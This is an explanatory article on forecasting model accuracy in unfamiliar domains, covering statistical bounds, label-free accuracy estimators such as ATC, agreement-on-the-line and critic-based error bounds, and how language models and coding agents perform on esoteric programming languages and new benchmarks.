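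Hoeffding's margin is as wide as 61 points because it allows for populations in which the model does far worse at a few hospitals than at the rest. If the five scores are 94%, 95%, 95%, 95% and 96%, the usual interval based on the spread of the scores (Student's t) gives an average of 95% with a margin of only 0.9 points, but it assumes that accuracies are roughly normally distributed across hospitals. Suppose instead that the model gets about 95% at nine hospitals in ten and 30% at the tenth, perhaps because that hospital uses a different type of scanner. The true average is then 88.5%. The chance that five randomly drawn hospitals include none of the bad ones is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and in that case the forecaster would get a misleadingly narrow interval.

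Even that margin requires domains drawn at random, and researchers don't assemble benchmarks that way. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a widely used test suite of seven datasets. One of them, PACS, has four domains (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), which were not drawn at random from all styles of picture. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how designers of image datasets choose a kind of shift, such as a change of style, background or location, and notes that most datasets cover only one.

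Such choices make sense for comparing training methods, but they leave it unknown how the benchmarks relate to future domains. Hospitals that publish their radiographs may have better equipment than those that don't, and adding more hospitals that publish would not correct for this. The domains may also depend on one another. One CIFAR-10 benchmark applies 19 kinds of distortion to the same test photographs, so it is much less informative than 19 independent domains would be.

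### The next single domain

A buyer usually cares about one hospital, and a good average doesn't limit how badly the model could do there. An average of 90% could mean 90% at every hospital, or 100% at nine out of ten hospitals and 0% at the rest. Testing at a hundred hospitals would estimate the average to within 14 points, but that estimate wouldn't rule out either case.

Drawing domains at random limits the chance that a model will do worse in the next domain than in all those tested. If five tested hospitals and the next one are drawn at random from the same population, each of the six is equally likely to be the one where the model does worst, so the chance that it is the next one is at most one in six. With 100 tested hospitals, the chance is at most one in 101. This doesn't limit how much worse the model might do there.

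A model's average accuracy on tested domains can be far higher than its accuracy on a new one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses three domains of coloured digits. Colour goes with the label in 90% of the images in the first domain and 80% in the second, but the relation is reversed in 90% of the images in the third. A model that relies on colour alone would score 90%, 80% and 10%, so its 85% average over the first two domains would be a poor forecast for the third. The standard training methods in the study also did well on the first two domains and badly on the third. Adding a fourth domain in which colour went with the label 70% of the time left a large gap between the worst and the typical accuracy. The gap narrowed considerably when the extra domain instead had the colours reversed in 80% of images.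 The size of the gap therefore depended on whether the collection included another domain with the relation reversed, which can't be determined from the number of domains.

To set a limit for a single new domain, a forecaster has to make assumptions about what that domain can be like. Some of the theoretical work that *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* reviews assumes that every new domain is a mixture of known ones. A model's accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of its accuracies on the parts, so it can't be lower than the model's accuracy on the worst part. If the model's lowest true accuracy among the five hospitals is 94%, it will be at least 94% accurate at any hospital whose cases and diagnoses are a mixture of theirs. The limit doesn't apply to a hospital where half the patients have an implant that no patient at the five hospitals has had,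 because that hospital isn't such a mixture.

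## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs

Scores from other hospitals help little if the new hospital differs from all of them, but a forecaster may have unlabelled inputs from the new one. Running the model on these inputs shows its answers, its confidence and how often it agrees with other models, but not which answers are right. To estimate accuracy, a method must therefore assume that some relation between these observations and correctness is the same in the target domain as in the source domain.

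Importance weighting assumes that the correct answer to each input stays the same in the new domain. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as a common assumption and notes that most research on estimating performance without labels has relied on strong assumptions about where the change between domains comes from. Methods based on confidence or agreement don't need weights, but their assumptions are often harder to state.

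### Counting confident answers

A neural network classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. The simplest forecast of accuracy is the average confidence on the target inputs. This works if the model is calibrated there, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. Developers can calibrate a model on source data by rescaling its confidences, but Garg and colleagues note that such a model is seldom calibrated in a domain it has not seen. Another method, difference of confidences, takes the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence between source and target. This works even if the model is overconfident, as long as its confidence and accuracy fall by the same amount, as they do when it is ten points too confident in both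 domains.

Garg and colleagues' own method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), counts confident answers instead of averaging confidences:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out source examples. Suppose it gets 90% of 10,000 right.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 90% of those examples exceed. Suppose it is 0.7, with 9,000 examples above it and 1,000 below.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled target inputs and count how many exceed the same threshold.
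4. If 72% do, predict an accuracy of 72%.

The threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps 400 of the 9,000 confident answers are wrong and 400 of the 1,000 others are right. These exceptions cancel out, and the forecast is exact if they also cancel out in the target:

true accuracy = share above the threshold − share above it but wrong + share below it but right

Suppose the model's confidence is above the threshold on 7,200 of 10,000 target inputs. If 700 of those answers are wrong and 700 of the answers below the threshold are right, the accuracy is 72%. If 2,500 of the answers above the threshold are wrong instead of 700, the accuracy is 54%, but the forecaster sees the same confidences.

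ATC can still predict accuracy when a model relies on a shortcut. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that uses one fully reliable feature and one shortcut. When the shortcut points to the right answer, the classifier is right and confident. When it points to the wrong answer, the two features conflict, and the classifier makes more errors and is less confident. Suppose that the classifier is wrong in 40% of conflicting cases, and that its confidence falls below the threshold in 40% of them. If a quarter of source cases are conflicting, the accuracy is 90%, and so is the share of cases above the threshold. If 70% of target cases are conflicting, both figures fall to 72%. ATC's estimate is therefore correct however often the features conflict.

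This result depends on the reliable feature being as strong in the target as in the source. If that feature is much weaker in the target, it no longer offsets the shortcut, and the classifier can make wrong predictions with high confidence. ATC then overestimates accuracy.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on many image and text datasets. On natural variations of ImageNet, its forecasts were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 1.6 and 2.4. The errors were much larger when the target contained new subtypes of familiar categories, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. Across four such datasets, ATC's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 when the subtypes were the same as in training. The other methods had larger errors than ATC on the new subtypes.

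### Agreement between models

Checking whether two models agree doesn't require labels either. One simple method is to train the same network twice with different random seeds and use the rate of disagreement as the estimated error rate. If the two networks disagree on 28% of target inputs, the predicted accuracy is 72%. The method fails if the networks make the same mistakes.

Baek and colleagues plotted how often pairs of neural networks agree in the source against how often they agree in the target. When the networks' accuracies fell on a line, their agreement rates did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. This relation, which they call agreement-on-the-line, makes it possible to draw the previous section's accuracy line without target labels, and it does not require disagreement to equal error.

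A forecaster can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy. Suppose pairs of networks that agree on 80% of source inputs agree on 60% of target inputs, and pairs that agree on 95% in the source agree on 80% in the target. This gives the same line as the earlier example with accuracies, so a network with 98% accuracy in the source should get about 87% in the target. A more precise version also uses each network's agreement with the others in the target and solves for all their accuracies together, which requires at least three networks.

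The table compares this version with ATC. The errors are average differences between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Target | R², accuracy line | R², agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs for CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| New photographs for ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
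| Later satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

The agreement line fit poorly only in the two cases where the accuracy line also did. A forecaster can see the poor fit without labels and treat the estimate with caution. ATC had large errors on the same data, with no comparable sign that its estimates were unreliable.

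The method needs several networks, but they can be snapshots from a single training run. Using such snapshots, Baek and colleagues estimated accuracy to within an average of 2.2 points on new photographs for CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points on those for ImageNet. The method does need neural networks, because for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, agreement sometimes followed a line, but not the same line as accuracy.

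Nobody has a full explanation for why the two lines match, so using one in place of the other assumes that they will keep matching as they did in past tests. Measuring agreement also can't detect a change in the correct answers. If hospital B adopted a new definition of a disease, the networks would agree as often as before, no matter how many of their answers had become wrong. Networks that all rely on the same shortcut could also keep agreeing after that shortcut stops working.

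### Distances between distributions

Other methods measure how far the target inputs, or the model's outputs on them, are from those in the source domain. Converting this distance into an accuracy estimate often requires labelled data from several other domains. The forecaster fits a line relating distance to accuracy in those domains and uses it to predict accuracy in the new one, which assumes that the new domain follows the same line.

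Garg and colleagues tested this assumption by using the difference of confidences as the distance. They fitted a line on domains with familiar subtypes and applied it to domains with new ones. On a dataset of living things, the line reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points, and it used no labelled target domains. The relation between distance and accuracy differed for the new subtypes, and the forecaster could not have known this beforehand.

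Confidence optimal transport (COT) uses only the source and target domains. It compares the model's predicted probabilities in the target with the true labels in the source, and calculates how much probability would have to move from one answer to another to make the two distributions match. Suppose half the patients at hospital A are ill, and at hospital B the model answers "ill" for 70% of patients with full confidence. At least 20% of its answers would have to change to restore an even split, so COT predicts an error rate of 20%. But if 70% of B's patients are ill, every answer could be right. COT therefore assumes that each true label is about as common in the target as in the source. It can also miss errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of missed cases and false alarms.

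*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses a similar method for radar detectors and takes the label frequencies from training as the reference. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. Changes in how often the detector gave each answer also affected them less than they affected estimates based on average confidence.

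### Bounds from a critic

All these methods give a single estimate, which may be too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead use disagreement to set an upper limit on the error rate. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to give the same answers as the model on source inputs and different answers on target inputs. If h is the model and c the critic, the bound is

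ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + [ ε_T(h, c) − ε_S(h, c) ] + √( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) )

As before, ε(h) is an error rate and ε(h, c) is a rate of disagreement, here measured on samples of n_S source and n_T target inputs. Suppose the model has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. The first two terms total 32%. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and 99% confidence, the last term adds 3.4 points, so the limit is 35.4%. With only 68 target inputs, as in the smallest of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the last term would be about 19 points.

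The critic corresponds to the second hypothetical hospital in the two-worlds argument. It is a possible rule for the correct answers that fits the source and gives the model the lowest possible accuracy in the target. An unrestricted critic could contradict the model on every input unlike those in the source, which would make the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only critics that are linear functions of the network's internal features or of its outputs.

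They assume that the rule for the correct answers produces no larger a gap between the domains than the critic does. Apart from sampling error, this is the same as assuming that the bound holds. They argue that the critic is trained to give answers that make the model fail, whereas nobody chose the correct answers for that purpose. They also cite evidence that simple rules based on a network's existing features can do well in new domains.

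Unlike Ben-David and colleagues' bound, this one concerns only the model in use, so it requires no search over pairs of models.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true error, and the share of forecasts in which the true error was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average gap (points) | True error no higher than predicted |
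|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% |
| Critic using all features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Critic using outputs only | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic using outputs only, no sampling allowance | 8.3 | 76% |

ATC had the smallest average gap but overestimated accuracy 70% of the time. The older methods also overestimated accuracy most where the true accuracy was lowest. Rosenfeld and Garg tried to make these methods' forecasts more conservative by fitting an adjustment on all but one dataset and testing it on the remaining one. The adjusted methods still fell short of the intended reliability, and their average gaps became larger than the critic's.

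The condition is likely to fail when developers have trained a network to represent source and target inputs similarly, because the critic then finds it hard to treat the domains differently, even if the model makes many more errors in the target. For these networks, the limit calculated from the outputs held in only 75% of cases, compared with 18% for ATC. The random compression in the earlier part-of-speech experiment caused a similar problem.

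*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) addresses a problem that arises when some target inputs closely resemble source inputs. Training then rewards the critic for both agreeing and disagreeing with the model on nearly identical inputs, which can make the critic more pessimistic than necessary. Mishra and Liu train a domain classifier and weight each target input by its estimated probability of coming from the target, so inputs that could equally well have come from the source count for less. They report tighter limits that were still reliable.

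The overlap-aware version also requires that, where the domains overlap, the model disagrees with the true rule no more often in the target than in the source. Like Rosenfeld and Garg, Mishra and Liu assume that both domains share one rule for the correct answers. Without a shared rule, they have to add the joint error λ from Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which nobody can measure without target labels.

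### A comparison on 29 datasets

Most of these methods come from papers that tested them on a few datasets. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The test data include artificially degraded images, images with new photographic styles or backgrounds, images from new camera locations or hospitals, two collections of text, and groups of people or animals on which models tend to do badly.

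Only a few of the ten methods predict an accuracy. The others produce a score that should be higher for more accurate models. Yu and colleagues therefore measured the rank correlation between each method's outputs and the models' true accuracies on each dataset. A value of 1 means the method ranked all the models correctly, 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the true one, and −1 means its ranking was exactly reversed.

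The table gives results for four methods that did relatively well overall. Neighbourhood invariance checks whether the model's answer stays the same when an image is slightly altered. COTT is a version of COT that applies a threshold to the costs of moving probability. The last column shows how many of the ten methods Yu and colleagues consider effective, meaning that the correlation was above 0.7.

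| Dataset and shift | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial degradation | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.818 | 0.990 | 9 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.845 | 0.986 | 5 |
| DomainNet, new styles | 0.841 | 0.433 | 0.235 | 0.874 | 2 |
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.540 | 0.618 | 0 |
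| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | −0.513 | 0.668 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, water birds on land | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.194 | −0.883 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0.027 | −0.825 | 0 |
| CheXpert, women who are ill | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.786 | −0.853 | 1 |

ATC's ranking of models correlated almost perfectly with the true ranking on CIFAR-10-C (0.951) but was essentially unrelated to it on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays (0.052). Six of the ten methods had a negative correlation on CheXpert, so the model they rated highest would tend to be a bad one. No method was effective on every dataset. Agreement's correlation passed 0.7 on 20 of the 29, and ATC's on 19.

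Most methods did well on artificially degraded images, which are also the images that earlier papers used most. Many of those papers compared only models with the same architecture, which gave correlations close to 1. Yu and colleagues mixed architectures, as someone choosing among available models would, so their results are a better guide to practical use. However, the average correlations they report for each dataset are somewhat too low, because they include one method, Meta-Distribution Energy, unchanged. Its correlation was strongly negative even on easy datasets, perhaps because its score runs in the opposite direction. On CIFAR-10-C, the average is 0.746 with this method and 0.921 without it.

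The size of the shift doesn't explain the failures by itself. Neighbourhood invariance got worse as images became more degraded, but nearly all methods worked on NICO++, where the backgrounds differ greatly. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the shift there is mostly in the inputs, while the relation between inputs and correct answers changes little.

They explain the subgroup datasets differently, suggesting that shortcuts may make models confidently wrong. In the CelebA training data, most people with blond hair are women. A model can learn this association and confidently classify blond men as not blond. ATC counts those answers as correct. A conflict between the features lowered confidence in the simple classifier that Garg and colleagues analysed, but apparently doesn't lower it enough here.

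To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues tested five of the methods on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They ran the methods separately on each kind of object, which produced subgroups without a strong shortcut. The average correlation of the five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 for each kind, compared with −0.50 on CheXpert. Testing on a single category therefore doesn't seem to cause the failure by itself, which supports the shortcut explanation.

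However, the datasets also differ in other ways. The CelebA target has only 180 images, so even the true ranking of the models is uncertain. The check also left out COT and COTT, which had the most negative correlations on Waterbirds and CelebA. Yu and colleagues point out that both methods assume a small change in how often each answer occurs, and the subgroup datasets violate this assumption as much as possible. Every patient in the CheXpert target is ill, so a perfect model would answer "ill" every time. COT would compare these answers with the mixture of ill and healthy patients in the source and predict many errors. A worse model that called some of the patients healthy would match the source better and get a higher predicted accuracy. This can reverse the ranking even if no model relies on a shortcut.

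### Ranking models and stating their accuracy

Ranking models correctly is easier than estimating their accuracy, because a method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points still ranks them perfectly. A correlation of 0.951 can help a hospital choose among models, but it doesn't show whether the best of them is good enough to use.

ATC may not identify the best model, even when it ranks models well overall. In one test on NICO++, it had a rank correlation of 0.952 across all models. Eight of its top ten models were in the true top ten, but the correlation between predicted and true order within its top ten was only 0.455. Most of the overall correlation came from separating good models from bad ones.

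The same distinction applies to ranking domains for a single model. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) used two collections of text. The first contains over 14,000 tweets from 15 American cities, and the task was to classify each tweet as offensive or not. The second contains 3,000 Amazon reviews for each of 15 types of product, and the task was to classify each review as positive, neutral or negative.

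They trained or prompted a base classifier on one city or product type and recorded its mistakes. A second model, the error predictor, learned from these examples to predict whether the classifier would get a given text wrong. They used the number of predicted errors to estimate the classifier's accuracy in each of the other domains, then ranked the domains by estimated accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between this order and the true one, averaged over the domains used for training.

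| Method | Tweets, by city | Amazon reviews, by product type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B as error predictor | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as error predictor | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini as error predictor | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| RoBERTa as error predictor | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| Linear model as error predictor | 0.126 | 0.346 |
| Similarity of meaning between labels | 0.042 | 0.302 |

Someone who picked Gemma because it was the best error predictor on tweets would have got a useless ranking of product types. Llama did reasonably well on both, but a correlation of 0.392 still leaves many domains in the wrong order.

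Rammouz and colleagues conclude that a ranking of domains is more reliable when their true accuracies are far apart and the predicted errors match the classifier's actual errors. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.8 percentage points across cities but only 1.5 across product types, so smaller estimation errors could change the order of the product types. With 3,000 reviews per type, chance alone moves a measured accuracy by about 0.8 points, so some of the differences between product types were probably noise. When they artificially widened the gaps between domains, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 in conditions like those of the tweets.

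A forecaster can't confirm either condition without target labels. They can check whether the error predictor finds the classifier's mistakes on fresh source examples, and reject it if it doesn't. They can also check whether the estimated accuracies are all within a point or two of each other, in which case their order means little. But a wide spread might only reflect the error predictor's own mistakes.

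### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on what the forecaster believes has changed. The table lists signs that this belief is wrong or that another condition of the method does not hold.

| Belief about the shift | Suitable method | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs has changed, and the source includes every kind | Importance weighting | A few source examples carry most of the weight, or a domain classifier is almost always right |
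| Only the frequency of each answer has changed | Estimating the new frequencies and weighting the error rate for each answer | No mixture of the model's outputs for sick and healthy source patients reproduces its outputs in the target |
| The inputs are somewhat harder, and the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy | ATC | The model is very confident about a group that was rare in training, or confidence rises on inputs that should be harder |
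| The same, and several neural networks are available | Agreement-on-the-line | The agreement rates don't form a line, or the networks probably share a shortcut |
| Each answer is about as frequent as before | COT or COTT | Local records suggest a different prevalence |
| The inputs have changed in unknown ways but the rule for correct answers has not, and an overestimate would be costly | A limit from a critic, or the overlap-aware version if many target inputs resemble source inputs | Training made the domains look alike, or the critic is slow to learn to agree with the model on source inputs |
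| A shortcut may have failed, or the target consists mainly of an unusual subgroup | None of these alone; label some cases from the affected group | The source contains few cases in which the shortcut is wrong |

A real shift can combine more than one type. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* covers cases where the population changes and a fault appears in the data at the same time. If a hospital begins to treat older patients in the same month that its scanner develops a defect, importance weights for age will account for only part of the change.

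Comparing methods can also reveal errors. If ATC predicts 85% accuracy and the agreement line predicts 65%, at least one of them is off by 10 points or more. Similar predictions are less conclusive, because a shortcut shared by several networks can make both methods overestimate accuracy.

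## Forecasting language models on unfamiliar requests

Most of the forecasting methods described so far need a sample from the source domain. Hardly anyone outside the company that built a large language model has a sample of its training text. That text is vast and developers disclose little of what it contains, so a forecaster often can't tell whether a request is out-of-distribution.

### What counts as unfamiliar

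A forecaster who doesn't know what is in the training data can underestimate or overestimate a model. A request that looks specialised may have thousands of similar examples in the training text. Benchmark problems may also have leaked into that text, in which case the score doesn't measure performance on unseen problems. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a study in which some models' accuracy was up to 8% higher on a well-known set of school arithmetic problems than on a newly written set of the same kind.

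When a model's training text is public, researchers can count how often a term appears in it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues did this for GPT-J, a small open model, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). GPT-J was much more accurate on problems whose numbers were common in its training text. In some tests, its accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. Outsiders can't repeat this for today's leading commercial models, so they look for substitutes. Sharma and Chopra, for instance, use the number of public code repositories as a rough measure of how much code in a programming language a model has seen.

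A request can be new in its wording or in the skill it requires, and often it is new in only one of these ways, as were the altered competition problems that Lin and colleagues gave to GPT-4.1. Comparing a request with the training text tends to detect new wording better than new skills, even when the forecaster has a complete copy of that text. A forecast based on this comparison may therefore leave out skill, making it one of the omitted variables discussed earlier.

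A language model's results also depend on the set-up, which includes the prompt, the tools, the output limit and the number of attempts. Post-training may have left habits that only some prompts bring out, such as the incidental patterns described earlier. A forecast of the model's accuracy has no single right answer unless it specifies the set-up.

### Programming in rare languages

Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench, released in March 2026, tests models on the same programming problems in different languages. It contains 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers, sorting a list or counting primes, at four levels of difficulty. Models have to solve them in five "esoteric" languages, which have almost no practical use. A program counts as correct only if it produces exactly the right output in all six test cases.

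The table gives the best result across five models and five ways of prompting. The repository counts come from tags on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

| Language | How a program works | Public repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary text with named variables | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands that move along a strip of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0% |
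| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, followed in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | A play whose dialogue does the arithmetic | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest level, even though each prompt included the language's documentation.

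Solved examples in the prompt made almost no difference. Across the five languages, the five models solved 26 of 2,000 tasks from the documentation alone and 31 when they also saw three solved examples. Sharma and Chopra put the average gain at 0.8 percentage points, but their results table implies about 0.25. Either gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Running the program, showing the model its errors and letting it try again, up to five times, helped more. With this feedback, GPT-5.4 solved nine problems instead of two in Befunge-98 and five instead of two in Brainfuck.

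The Python results show that the models could handle the underlying problems, but not why they failed in the other languages. Sharma and Chopra favour scarce training data as the explanation, but these languages are also awkward by design, and the scores don't follow the repository counts. Befunge-98 got the best score and Whitespace the worst, even though Befunge-98 has fewer repositories. The paper nevertheless groups Whitespace with the scarcest languages and Befunge-98 with the better represented ones.

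In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone can't explain why models do poorly in languages like Brainfuck, since AI systems have won medals at mathematics olympiads and improved on long-standing algorithms. But someone can be good at proofs and still lose track of a pointer in Brainfuck. Their comparison with Rust and other less common mainstream languages, where models do well, is more relevant, but Rust also looks much more like the languages that models know best. Resemblance does seem to matter. They cite an earlier study in which solved examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a terse language derived from Python. They acknowledge that settling the cause would take a controlled experiment, for example one that varies how often models see an artificial language of fixed complexity in training.

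Whatever the cause, a perfect score on these problems in Python did not rule out almost complete failure on the same problems in another language.

### The same model with tools

The failure also depended on the set-up. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) repeated the test in June with coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

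Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could test programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. Each submission returned only the number of hidden tests passed, out of six. The table gives the share of problems solved, next to the same agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real repair tasks from Python projects.

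| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
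| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 had solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any one language, but it solved 319 of 320 when run as an agent. The languages' order of difficulty also changed, with Whitespace, in which no model had solved any problems, becoming the easiest of the four or tying for easiest for every agent.

The earlier results had led to much stronger conclusions. The abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, concluded that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't enable genuine learning. The benchmark's website gives a best overall score of 3.8% from the first version and suggests that models' coding ability is far narrower than mainstream benchmarks imply. The agents' results don't contradict the finding about examples, since the agents learned from running code. But a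 prediction of GPT-5.4's score with a file system and an interpreter would have been nearly 90 percentage points too low if it had been based on the earlier scores.

The strongest agents often wrote and debugged a Python program that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, rather than writing that code themselves. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand to add two numbers, and it failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed all six. In Python, Opus could name memory cells and reuse code that it would have had to write out each time in Brainfuck.

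Sharma and colleagues tested how much generators mattered by forbidding them. GPT-5.4 then solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, compared with 79 when it could use them. Opus fell from 64 to 27. In the earlier study, with only five attempts and no files of its own, GPT-5.4 had solved five. The two studies differ in several ways, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of each tool, but most of the final score clearly came from the tools and the strategy they allowed.

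Describing the strategy to weaker agents hardly helped them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the written advice, and GPT-5.4 mini went from five to eight. When Sharma and colleagues gave them working Python helper code that contained no solutions to the problems, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53. Haiku 4.5 solved only seven, and more chances to run code didn't help it either. A firm using a model with an in-house programming language could therefore get very different results depending on which helper code it supplies, and a cheaper model might not benefit.

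These agents would have been hard to tell apart on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 are 1.4 points apart, compared with 88.4 points on the rare languages. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.6. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, would have been a better guide, with a rank correlation of 0.89. With only six agents, either correlation could be largely due to chance. But Terminal-Bench also requires an agent to try things and react to the results, which may be closer to the skill needed for the rare languages.

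Sharma and colleagues describe the languages as much rarer in public code than mainstream ones. They can't inspect the closed models' training data, and they don't claim that the languages were absent from training.

### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case because the player has to work out the rules of each game, whereas EsoLang-Bench supplies the documentation. The best score of any leading model was 0.50% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

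The series shows how quickly a forecast about "language models" can go out of date, although it compares different models and doesn't show a single system learning to play. The leading models in March failed at such games, but a forecast that the leading models six months later would also fail would have been wrong.

The score of 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between models. A customer who plans to use OpenAI's features might learn more from the 99.9% score, and one who plans to use neither harness can't take either score as a forecast.

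So far, the errors have gone in both directions. Python scores greatly overstated how well models could program in rare languages without tools, and the scores without tools then greatly understated how well GPT-5.4 could do as an agent. Forecasters therefore can't avoid errors just by lowering a known score whenever a domain is unfamiliar.

### Forecasting from a description

Someone with only a written description of a new task can look up how models did on similar tasks. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Look Before You Leap*. They gave a language model a description of a benchmark with identifying details removed, along with the planned set-up, and asked it to predict the score. The model could search the literature for comparable results, but it had no access to the paper that reported the score or to any of the benchmark's questions.

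For tasks scored by accuracy, the model's most confident forecasts were off by less than ten percentage points on average. In another test, GPT-5 forecast results for newly released datasets whose papers were not yet searchable, and its predictions still had some value.

An error of up to ten points may be acceptable when deciding which experiments to run first, but it could determine whether a hospital can use a system. This method also depends on the literature containing something comparable. In spring 2026, a search based on a description of EsoLang-Bench would have found earlier work on obscure programming languages, nearly all of it done without agents. The description would also have had to mention the tools, since the same model could score 6% or 99% on the same 80 Brainfuck problems depending on which tools it had.

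### Forecasting from other benchmark scores

A forecaster may know how the model scored on other benchmarks and how other models scored on the target benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores.

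BenchPress first applies the logit transform, ln(s/(100 − s)), to each percentage score s. Like the probit transform used for the accuracy lines, it spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. It then rescales every benchmark so that its scores average zero with a standard deviation of one, and fits

prediction = general level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets reflect the model's average performance and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model, v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark, and their products correct for models being better at some kinds of task than at others. BenchPress chooses all four numbers by fitting the known scores.

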